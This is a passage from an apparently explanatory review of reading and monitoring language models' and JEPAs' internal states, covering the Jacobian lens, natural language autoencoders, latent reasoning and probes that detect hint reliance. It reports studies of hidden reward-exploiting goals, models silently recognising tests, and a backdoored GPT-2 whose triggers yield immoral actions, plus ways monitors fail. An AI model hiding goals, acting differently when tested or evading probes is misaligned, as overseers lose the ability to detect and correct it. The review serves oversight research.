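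The Jacobian lens can show intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network were noisy, and those from the last few layers mostly showed the next token.

### Swapping France for China

To find out whether the model uses these states, the researchers edited them. Every word has its own lens vector at each layer. The researchers measured how much of a state lay along the vectors for "France" and "China", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. They made the same edit at every position in a band of middle layers, regardless of the question in the prompt.

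The prompts asked for France's capital, language, continent and currency. After the swap, Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper. A single edit produced the correct answer for China in all four cases, so the computations behind the answers must draw on a shared representation of the country.

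The swap was less reliable in a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. It put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the edit.

The researchers also changed intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps succeeded 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the swaps probably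 didn't work just because the "spider" vector contained a little of the answer "8".

These experiments measure the effect in the model's answers, so they avoid the circularity of the steering tests that relied on another probe. They also don't depend on the model describing its own reasoning honestly.

The Jacobian lens also picked up hidden goals that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit biases in the system that graded it. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, but the logit lens showed neither. The researchers knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how often an overseer would notice an unknown goal in a list of 25 words.

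### What the Jacobian lens misses

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, although only some depended on it.

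Sometimes the information does not appear in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the line-length vectors did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model for the length directly, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also become so routine that the lens would not show it.

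The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. An overseer who saw "user", "model" and "deceive" in a list could not tell who was deceiving whom. The researchers could not make sense of the words at some positions.

The lens can express at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's states, but this part affected the model's answers more than the rest did in a test of 90 questions with an unstated step. The researchers built a separate probe for the missing concept and split it into a part that lens vectors could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The effect of swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent when they also kept the swap from changing the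 lens part in later layers.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also from Anthropic, translate states into several sentences instead of a word list. They train two copies of the language model:

1. The verbaliser receives a state h and writes an explanation z.
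2. The reconstructor receives only the text z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the original state.
3. Training lowers the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from the error directly, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to good reconstructions.

The researchers report the share of variance explained. If always guessing the average state gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Before this training, both copies learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense.

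The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also used the explanations to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, reconstructed one state from the original explanation and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's state. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only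 about half the time.

This edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often. The replacement word didn't name the answer, so this is better evidence than the first test that the explanation described something the model used.

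Individual sentences can still be wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring positions. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims. As training improved reconstruction, the rate of false claims stayed about the same, so a good reconstruction score does not show that a particular sentence is correct.

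Despite this, the explanations suggested that the model sometimes suspected a test without writing so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of Opus 4.6's transcripts had explanations suggesting that the model recognised a test. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Nobody can observe what the model believes, but this measure fell when the researchers steered against evaluation awareness and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

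An autoencoder could miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. It also takes a lot of compute, because explaining each state requires about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The next section covers monitors that other researchers have trained on verbalised latent states.

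### Four readouts for embedding predictors

A JEPA has no vocabulary table, so its readout has to come from an added component. The main options are:

| Readout | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel decoder | Embeddings of a scene | Image or video | Match with the original frames |
| Symbol codebook | One embedding | One of a few numbered symbols | Distance to the nearest codebook vector |
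| Text decoder, as in VL-JEPA | Predicted embedding of an answer | Sentence | The predictor learns to match the correct answer's embedding; the decoder is not part of this training |
| Talker, as in JEPA-Reasoner | Chain of embeddings | Text | Match with the correct tokens |

### Pixel decoders

Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to turn embeddings of robot videos from V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder back into frames, minimizing the squared pixel error. They then applied this decoder unchanged to the embeddings that the world model V-JEPA 2-AC predicted. The decoded frames show approximately what the model predicts will happen after a sequence of robot actions.

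Squared error again favours an average, this time over the details that the embedding doesn't specify. If 70 percent of the training clips with the same embedding show a red cup and 30 percent show a blue one, the decoder minimises its error by drawing a reddish purple cup. Blur and odd colours can therefore show where the embedding lacks information. But if every cup in the training videos is red, the decoder will draw a red cup even when the embedding contains no information about colour.

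Blur may also come from the decoder. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), reconstructions from a frozen world model became more accurate as the decoder's training continued, although the embeddings stayed the same. Decoders can also be large. The one in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) has 154 million parameters, compared with 94 million in the network that predicts the next state.

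*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) shows that decoded images can be hard to interpret. In predicted frames of PushT, the T-shaped block was in the right place, but its rotation was blurry and irrelevant objects had almost vanished. The paper cites this as support for its linear-probe results. In a second task, some irrelevant blocks appeared in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to the decoder hallucinating. A viewer could not tell from the image alone whether the error came from the world model's prediction or from the decoder.

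Diffusion decoders, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce sharper pictures but add more detail that doesn't come from the embedding. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained one on embeddings of every fourth video frame and had it generate the three frames in between. The resulting video runs smoothly at 20 frames per second, but three quarters of its frames have no embedding of their own.

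Zholus and colleagues used the same decoder for world models with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models' videos showed cloth folding and the gripper touching objects, while the smaller models' videos were blurred. Since the decoder was the same, the improvement probably came from the predictions. They also measured prediction error directly in the embeddings and found that it fell with scale, so their main result does not depend on the decoded videos. *H-JEPA* (2026) also uses its decoder only for visualisation and measures errors with probes.

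Two checks could help separate what the state contains from what the decoder adds. With a diffusion decoder, a researcher can generate several videos from the same embeddings. If a cup is red in one video and blue in another, the embeddings do not determine its colour. A researcher could also train the same decoder on embeddings and frames that have been shuffled so that they no longer match, which would show what it can produce from its knowledge of the dataset alone.

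A third check is to encode the picture again and compare the result with the original embedding s:

‖f(D(s)) − s‖

where D is the decoder and f is the encoder. A large difference means that the picture misrepresents the state. A small one is less informative, because if the encoder ignores colour, a red cup and a blue cup both pass.

### Discrete symbols

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) avoids decoders because of what it calls the "attribution problem". A language model attached to a video encoder can write fluent, accurate descriptions partly from its own knowledge, so good descriptions do not show how much the encoder contributed.

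Liu instead attached a codebook of eight vectors to a frozen V-JEPA 2. Each embedding z receives the number of the nearest codebook vector e_k:

symbol = the k that minimises ‖z − e_k‖

The codebook vectors are learned without labels from embeddings. For example, if e_1 = (0, 0) and e_2 = (1, 1), an embedding of (0.9, 0.7) becomes symbol 2. Liu then compared how often each symbol occurred in videos of actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or the timing of the motion.

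All three comparisons showed statistically significant differences, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action. Distinguishing two equally common actions perfectly takes one bit. With 0.117 bits, a guess based on one symbol would be right at most about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Only five of the eight symbols were actively used.

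Liu interprets the small differences as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in a largely shared way. The differences may also be small because eight symbols are too few to describe a vector with 1,024 dimensions. A larger codebook would help distinguish these explanations.

The paper also attributes any structure in the symbols entirely to V-JEPA 2's training, because the codebook uses no labels. That claim is too strong, because videos of different actions differ in their pixels, and even an untrained encoder preserves some of those differences. Liu compared the symbols with random noise, but a fairer baseline would be the same codebook on an untrained V-JEPA 2. The actions may differ in background or camera angle as well as in the intended property.

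Each symbol is only a number, so it carries no description, true or false. To find out what symbol 5 means, someone has to look at the clips that produce it, and the person or language model that names it may get it wrong.

### Text decoding in VL-JEPA

VL-JEPA (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) takes a video and a question and predicts the embedding of the answer. It consists of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, a predictor based on layers of a Llama language model, and a text encoder. The training loss brings the predicted embedding close to that of the correct answer and pushes embeddings of different examples apart, which prevents collapse. A small decoder turns the predicted embedding into text.

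For the question "What will happen here if I flip this light switch down?", the answers "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" share no words but can have similar embeddings. Only the decoder, not the predictor, has to choose between them, so the exact wording of the decoded text is weak evidence of what was predicted.

Chen and colleagues compared VL-JEPA, which predicts embeddings, with a token predictor that used the same vision encoder and training data. After 15 million examples, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, and the token predictor scored 7.1. VL-JEPA also ranked the right label among its top five for 41.0 percent of videos, compared with 27.2 percent for the token predictor. An embedding predictor can therefore produce useful text, but VL-JEPA's targets came from an existing text encoder, so part of its advantage may come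 from what that encoder had already learned.

VL-JEPA can also monitor a video continuously and decode only when the predicted embedding changes noticeably. In a test on long videos, this cut the number of decoding steps by a factor of 2.85 without lowering caption quality. An overseer using this method would also have to store the embeddings, since a brief event or slow change might not trigger the decoder.

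An overseer can also do without the decoder by writing candidate descriptions, such as "the person is holding a knife", and finding the one whose embedding is closest to the predicted embedding. This avoids invented sentences, but one candidate is always closest, even if none is correct.

The text encoder also has trouble with some differences in meaning. One test uses two correct descriptions of an image and a third, altered one, and checks whether the embeddings of the two correct descriptions are the most similar pair. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. When the altered description swapped two objects, the main VL-JEPA model succeeded 42.0 percent of the time and the model fine-tuned to answer questions succeeded 29.8 percent. A monitor based on these embeddings might therefore confuse "the robot hands the knife to the child" with "the child hands the knife to the robot".

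VL-JEPA scored 85.7 percent on POPE, about the same as the language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE tests whether models report objects that are not in an image. But VL-JEPA answered by choosing between candidate answers, so the score does not measure how often its text decoder mentions objects that are not there. Researchers could test this by encoding the decoder's sentence back into an embedding and comparing it with the predicted one. They could also give the decoder the average embedding of many videos and see which details it still adds.

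Even an accurate sentence reports only the predicted answer. It does not explain how the video encoder or the predictor arrived at it.

### A separate Talker in JEPA-Reasoner

Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2026), in *JEPA-Reasoner*, apply embedding prediction to reasoning itself. Their Reasoner first learns to predict tokens like an ordinary language model. The researchers then remove its output layer and train it to predict the embedding of what comes next, with the loss

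4 × (1 − cos(predicted embedding, target embedding))

The Reasoner produces a complete chain of embeddings before the system writes any text. A separate network, the Talker, learns to turn the chain into words while the Reasoner's weights stay fixed.

In one experiment, the Reasoner had to find the route from the root of a small tree to a given leaf. The Talker received only the embeddings for the route and never saw the tree or the target, so it could not solve the problem itself. The system still gave exactly the right route 99.87 percent of the time. Withholding the problem from the Talker is a good way to show that the answer was in the embeddings.

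But the Talker's text can omit part of what an embedding represents. Many of the Reasoner's embeddings were mixtures of two neighbouring nodes in the tree, and the correct node had the larger weight 99.89 percent of the time. If an embedding is 70 percent node B and 30 percent node C, the Talker outputs "B" and the reader doesn't learn that C was also represented. An overseer can recover both by comparing the embedding with the known embeddings of the tokens.

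The Talker used for ordinary language also sees earlier text, so it could continue a sentence plausibly without relying on the embeddings. The researchers report that this Talker depends critically on the Reasoner's output. A direct test would be to give the Talker the text of one problem and the embeddings of another, and see which it follows.

In a standard language model, the written chain of thought becomes input for later steps, so editing the text can change the answer. The Reasoner finishes its chain before the Talker writes anything, so the Talker's text is useful only as a translation of that chain, and editing the text does not change the chain.

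### The argument from vocabulary

In July 2026, a self-described non-specialist argued in a forum post that language models are easier to audit than JEPAs because language models' states are tied to a vocabulary. The formula for the Jacobian lens supports this argument. The matrix J_ℓ converts a middle-layer state into a final-layer state, but only the vocabulary table W_U turns the result into words. Derivatives can also be computed for a JEPA trained on video, but it has no table of labelled outputs.

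The argument is persuasive for models trained only on video. In the language models above, researchers can read an unstated concept, replace it and see the answer change as expected. The evidence for V-JEPA 2 consists mainly of probes, decoded pictures and steering tests that another probe evaluated.

However, a model that predicts embeddings can still have a vocabulary. VL-JEPA learns to predict embeddings of text, and JEPA-Reasoner's targets are embeddings of known tokens. Researchers can also connect an encoder to text after training it, in some cases with a single rotation that matches images to captions. The Jacobian lens works on images given to a language model, which suggests that training a model to produce text can connect its visual states to words.

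Such a connection to text covers only what the text describes, so captions that never name colours leave colour out. The alignment may also exist only in an added layer, so a description that matches the scene does not show that the original predictor uses the same information.

Words are also a poor format for some states. The Jacobian lens missed the line length that guided a language model's line breaks, and it worked badly for number words. A robot's world model has to represent angles, distances and forces, and most of these need numbers or a picture to describe. For these properties, a well-tested probe may be more useful to an overseer than a list of words, even if the model has a vocabulary.

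### What a Jacobian lens for a JEPA would need

The first part of the method carries over directly, because a JEPA's predictor is differentiable. Researchers could compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂ŝ_t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is an internal state of the encoder for one patch of the video and ŝ_t′ is a predicted embedding. This matrix would show how a state generally affects the model's predictions.

They would then need labelled directions to replace the vocabulary table. For the concept "cup", the direction u could be the average difference between the embeddings of clips with a cup and otherwise identical clips without one. The lens score would be ⟨u, J_ℓ h_ℓ⟩. They would have to choose each concept and collect clips for it, whereas a language model's vocabulary already contains tens of thousands of words. Aligned captions could supply many more directions, but only for things that captions describe.

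The averaging may also hide some effects. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the way motion is encoded depends on where in the frame it occurs. If a change in a state pushes the prediction one way on the left side of the frame and the opposite way on the right, the average effect is zero. Researchers could compute separate averages for different regions, or start from the middle layers, where the model encodes direction the same way across the frame.

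Finally, the method would have to pass a test like the France-to-China swap. As in the direct test for motion direction, researchers could replace "cup" with "ball" in the encoder's state and compare the predictions with a real clip of a ball in the same place. The swap should also change other predictions that depend on the object, such as whether it rolls when the table tilts.

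## Experiments that monitor written and latent reasoning side by side

Language models with latent reasoning provide the most direct test of what an overseer loses when it can't read a model's reasoning. Researchers can train one copy of a base model to write out its steps and another to carry them in vectors, then monitor both on the same questions. Both copies still predict tokens, so these experiments measure the effect of hiding the intermediate steps, not of predicting embeddings.

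### Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT

One problem in GSM8k, a collection of grade-school maths questions, is to work out how much Janet earns each day by selling her ducks' eggs. The ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model that reasons in writing produces two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and then the answer, 18.

Coconut, developed at Meta, starts from a model that writes such steps and removes them one at a time:

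1. The model first trains on the question, all the written steps and the answer.
2. In the next stage, one or more latent vectors, which the model feeds back to itself as input, replace the first step, "16 − 3 − 4 = 9".
3. The loss covers only the text that remains, which is "9 × 2 = 18" and the answer.
4. Later stages replace the remaining steps until only vectors stand between the question and the answer.

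As *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* points out, this loss trains a vector to help predict the text that follows, whether or not it stores the step it replaced. The first vector may therefore contain the number 9 or something else that leads to 18.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model on two tasks at once. As the "teacher", it reads the question and the written steps and gives the answer. As the "student", it produces six latent vectors and then the answer. A third loss compares the two at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer appears:

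alignment loss = average over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

Here h is the internal state at the colon, and training adjusts only the student's state to reduce the difference. The researchers leave the final step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, CODI solved 43.7 percent of GSM8k problems, compared with 44.1 percent for written reasoning and 19.1 percent for answering immediately. Without the alignment loss, CODI solved 24.5 percent. With the newer Llama-3.2-1B, it solved 55.6 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for written reasoning.

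Neither method specifies which vector should hold which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that this can make training unstable. When they gave Coconut a fifth latent vector, accuracy fell to 12.5 percent. The vectors had become nearly identical, and the words closest to them were mostly numbers, with the plus and minus signs gone. SIM-CoT therefore adds a decoder that must write out step k from vector k alone, and the decoder's error also trains the main model. This raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6 to 44.8 percent. The finished model runs without the decoder, but an overseer could keep it to read the vectors.

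*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) classifies Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised and SIM-CoT as strongly supervised. SIM-CoT's vectors might therefore be easier to monitor.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests whether a monitor can tell when a model has relied on a hint. Each question includes a hint that gives the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 18". The paper compares four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that writes its steps, one that answers immediately, and two that use CODI and SIM-CoT respectively.

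To label each case, they ran the model with and without the hint. A case counts as hint-reliant only if

answer with hint ≠ answer without hint, and answer with hint = hinted answer

Suppose that without the hint, the model forgets the baking, calculates (16 − 3) × 2 and answers 26. If it answers 18 with the hint, the label is 1. If it answers 18 both times, the label is 0, because the hint made no difference. The monitor sees only the run with the hint, so it can't compare the two answers. The researchers chose correct hints because a model rarely arrives at a random wrong answer by itself, so with wrong hints a monitor could detect reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

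The metric for each monitor was AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a random hint-reliant case a higher score than a random other case. Suppose a monitor scores two hint-reliant cases 0.9 and 0.4, and two other cases 0.6 and 0.1. The hint-reliant case has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.0. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an operator would still have to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms.

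The original models did not use the hints consistently. Giving CODI the correct answer lowered its accuracy on GSM8k from 55.5 to 30.7 percent. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models further on data that included hints. After this training, each model answered more than 93 percent of the questions correctly with a hint, and its accuracy without one was about the same as before. They saved versions of the models throughout the training so they could test the monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees.

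The monitors differed in what they could read:

- The simplest rule flagged every answer that matched the hint.
- An off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether the written reasoning supported the answer.
- Fine-tuned language models read the question and the visible output. For the latent models, some also read the vectors turned into text, either by the logit lens or by SIM-CoT's decoder.
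- Probes read the model's internal activations, usually at the answer itself.

### When written steps give the hint away

The researchers also found that, in maths, the answer contradicted the last written step in 79 percent of hint-reliant cases and 4 percent of other cases. For example, a model might write 13 × 2 = 26 and then give 18 as the answer. Checking for this contradiction alone would detect hint reliance with an AUROC of about 0.88.

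The question-answering task used ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. The reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26 percent of hint-reliant cases and 7 percent of others. Using this omission alone to detect hint reliance gives an AUROC of only about 0.60. In one such hint-reliant case, the model wrote that people usually use a comforter in the bedroom and then chose "living room". More often, it could give a plausible reason for the hinted option. To check that contradictions between the reasoning and the answer mattered, the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from random other questions. This raised the text monitor's average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

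The table shows the average AUROC of the main monitors. The "New" columns give results on datasets that the monitors had not trained on: SVAMP (maths) and SIQA (question answering about social situations). The scores in the other two columns are calculated from the published new-data scores and changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Model | What the monitor read | Maths | New maths | Questions | New questions |
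|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
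| SIM-CoT | Decoded steps and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In maths, an overseer with access to activations did almost as well without the written steps as with them. Even an overseer limited to text could nearly close the gap with the logit lens. In question answering, the probe on CODI did better than any monitor of the model with written steps. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

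SIM-CoT's decoder, which is designed to turn vectors into steps, worked poorly as a monitor. For the duck problem, it produced the correct steps 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, but also 16 × 2 = 32 and 24 − 8 = 16, which aren't part of the solution. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model answered "Fort Knox", but every decoded step was about people having a vacation in a house.

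### Losses on new questions

The probes on both latent models did much worse on SIQA than on ECQA. CODI's score fell by 0.17. SIM-CoT's fell by 0.25, leaving it at 0.53, barely better than guessing. The probe on the model with written steps lost only 0.05. The lack of readable steps can't explain the whole drop, though, because the probe on the model that did not reason at all lost only 0.06 and still scored 0.88. The drop may have more to do with how CODI and SIM-CoT were trained, or with how well the probes happened to fit ECQA.

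Some monitors may also have estimated how hard the question was instead of detecting the hint's influence. This can work because the hint is always correct, so every hint-reliant case is a question that the model gets wrong by itself. The results for the model without reasoning suggest that this happened. Its visible output is just an answer, and checking whether the answer matches the hint gave an AUROC of about 0.74 in maths. The fine-tuned monitor reached 0.87, and its only other input was the question. Probes may likewise detect the model's uncertainty. A monitor that works this way could miss a leaked answer to an easy question, or a behaviour unrelated to difficulty.

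### Recovering the latent steps

A monitor that outputs a single score doesn't explain what the model did. Several groups have therefore tried to recover the steps themselves. Shen and colleagues compared the words closest to CODI's vectors with the correct intermediate results, using only problems that the model had solved. The results matched 97.1 percent of the time for problems with one step, 83.9 percent for two and 75.0 percent for three. The decline may continue: *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found intermediate states only in tasks with fewer than three steps, according to a summary by Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

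Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with Coconut and CODI. They first checked whether the models needed their latent vectors by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers almost never changed, even with no latent vectors. Models with written reasoning needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps. In maths, the latent models did need some of their vectors, so the researchers looked for reasoning steps only in maths.

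In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the logit lens was applied to Coconut's vectors, the top-ranked tokens were 30, 40 and 70, in that order, with separator symbols in between.

To search for such traces automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-ranked words for each vector and worked backwards from the answer, looking for each result and the numbers used to compute it. They found a complete correct trace in 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models solved, depending on the model, and in 24 to 36 percent of those they got wrong. Traces borrowed from other problems turned up only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so few of the matches are likely to be chance. These searches could take numbers from the question. When every number had to be found in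 the vectors, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 percent, because these models mostly store results and not the numbers used to compute them.

An overseer usually doesn't know the correct steps, so the researchers also developed a method that doesn't need them:

1. Take the highest-ranked number for a vector, such as 40.
2. List the calculations that could produce it from the available numbers, such as 5 × 8.
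3. Change one of those numbers in the question and run the model again. If 8 becomes 9, the vector should now show 45.
4. Repeat this with three altered questions, then chain the confirmed steps together up to the answer.

On 460 problems, the method found a complete trace for 93 percent of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one of three checks. The rate fell to 84 percent when each step had to pass two checks and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower. The method works worst on these answers, where an overseer would most like to see the reasoning, although a missing trace is itself a warning that the answer may be wrong. Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by no more than 8 points between the two models.

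### Whether the models use the steps

These checks show that a vector changes with the question, but the answer may not depend on the vector. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in control models. One control used fixed, learned tokens in place of latent vectors and fed nothing back. Its decoded words matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Readable numbers at the right positions therefore do not prove latent reasoning.

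Removing the vectors gave clearer evidence, though it depended on the task:

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed | Logic puzzles | Logic puzzles, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Both models evidently use their vectors in arithmetic, but a model always trained with latent vectors may fail without them even if it could have learned to do the task another way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in latent vectors, all with the same weights. In maths, latent reasoning beat immediate answers by at most 5.9 points, and was slightly worse than them in two of the four models. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

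Patching experiments on CODI, which Ferreira and colleagues cite, tested the vectors' content more directly. The problems followed fixed templates with two intermediate values. For example, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, making 8, and each of the 8 then recruits 2 people, adding 16 for a final team of 24. The logit lens showed the 8 in the third vector and the 16 in the fifth. Replacing one of these vectors with an average from other problems with the same value left accuracy unchanged, but using an average from problems with different values lowered it. Replacing the vector that held the 16 also made the model give the answer that followed from the new value much more often, though not in most cases.

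The researchers then blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's states over many versions of each problem, and the model solved almost none of them. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, so the vectors helped mostly by supplying those values. The model still relied heavily on the question, which is one reason editing a single vector often fails to change the answer.

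Not every study found such effects. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on the output, while disturbing written steps had a large one, and the paper calls the vectors placeholders. How readable and influential the vectors are may depend on the training method. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses vectors with their own text decoder. The decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order for about half of the questions, more often than for any other method tested. When the researchers altered a question to change an intermediate value, the decoded text usually showed the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than with the other methods.

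### Probing a deliberately misaligned model

Arithmetic problems involve no harmful reasoning for a model to conceal. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) studies a case closer to what overseers worry about, using a Coconut-style version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The training data, MoralChain, consist of 12,000 social situations, each with one moral and one immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee planted two triggers. The "arming" trigger alone is paired with immoral reasoning but a moral action. When the "release" trigger is added, the action is immoral too.

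| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral actions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

An overseer who saw only the actions could hardly tell an armed model from a normal one. Ramjee trained a linear probe on each of six latent vectors to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, which lead to different actions. Ramjee then tested the probes on separating prompts with the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, which lead to similar actions. In this test, the probe on the first vector was 89.4 percent accurate, with an AUROC of 0.951. Accuracy fell with each later vector, reaching 58.3 percent on the sixth, where the AUROC was 0.651.

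Ramjee interprets this as a model that plans something immoral and then suppresses it, and recommends monitoring the early vectors. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found that early latent vectors have an important causal role. But a simpler explanation for Ramjee's result is that the probe could be detecting traces of the arming trigger, which is present on only one side of both the training and the test comparison. Those traces would plausibly be strongest right after the prompt and fade later. Adding a third trigger that appears equally often but has no effect on the reasoning would help settle this. If the probe also flagged prompts with the harmless trigger, it would be detecting triggers rather than immoral reasoning.

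Either way, the probe's position matters. A monitor that read only the last vector before the answer would have missed most of the signal here, whereas Ferreira and colleagues' best probes read the answer itself.

### Limits of the experiments

The largest model in the monitoring experiments has about a billion parameters, and its written reasoning in maths is only a few equations long. Deployed models write thousands of words and can do much more within a single step. A stronger model might also invent a convincing derivation of the hinted answer instead of contradicting itself. That would remove the most useful clue in Ferreira and colleagues' written traces, and latent reasoning would compare more favourably. But a stronger model might use its vectors in ways that are harder to read, as the results for Coconut on Llama suggest. None of the monitoring experiments tested models with recurrent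 depth, which repeat some of their layers before each token.

The researchers also trained the models to show the behaviour they were trying to detect, which was following hints or responding to triggers. This training may leave a simpler and stronger signal than a habit that develops by itself. Ferreira and colleagues could label every case by removing the hint and running the model again, and they generated 1,000 extra maths problems to train their probes. An operator looking for an unknown form of deception has no such labels. The drop on SIQA shows how much worse a monitor can perform when the behaviour stays the same but the questions change.

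Finally, none of the models had an incentive to hide what it was doing. Probes can lose accuracy when models are optimised against them, and so can monitors that read written reasoning. A comparison under such optimisation could therefore favour either kind of model.

### What carries over to a JEPA

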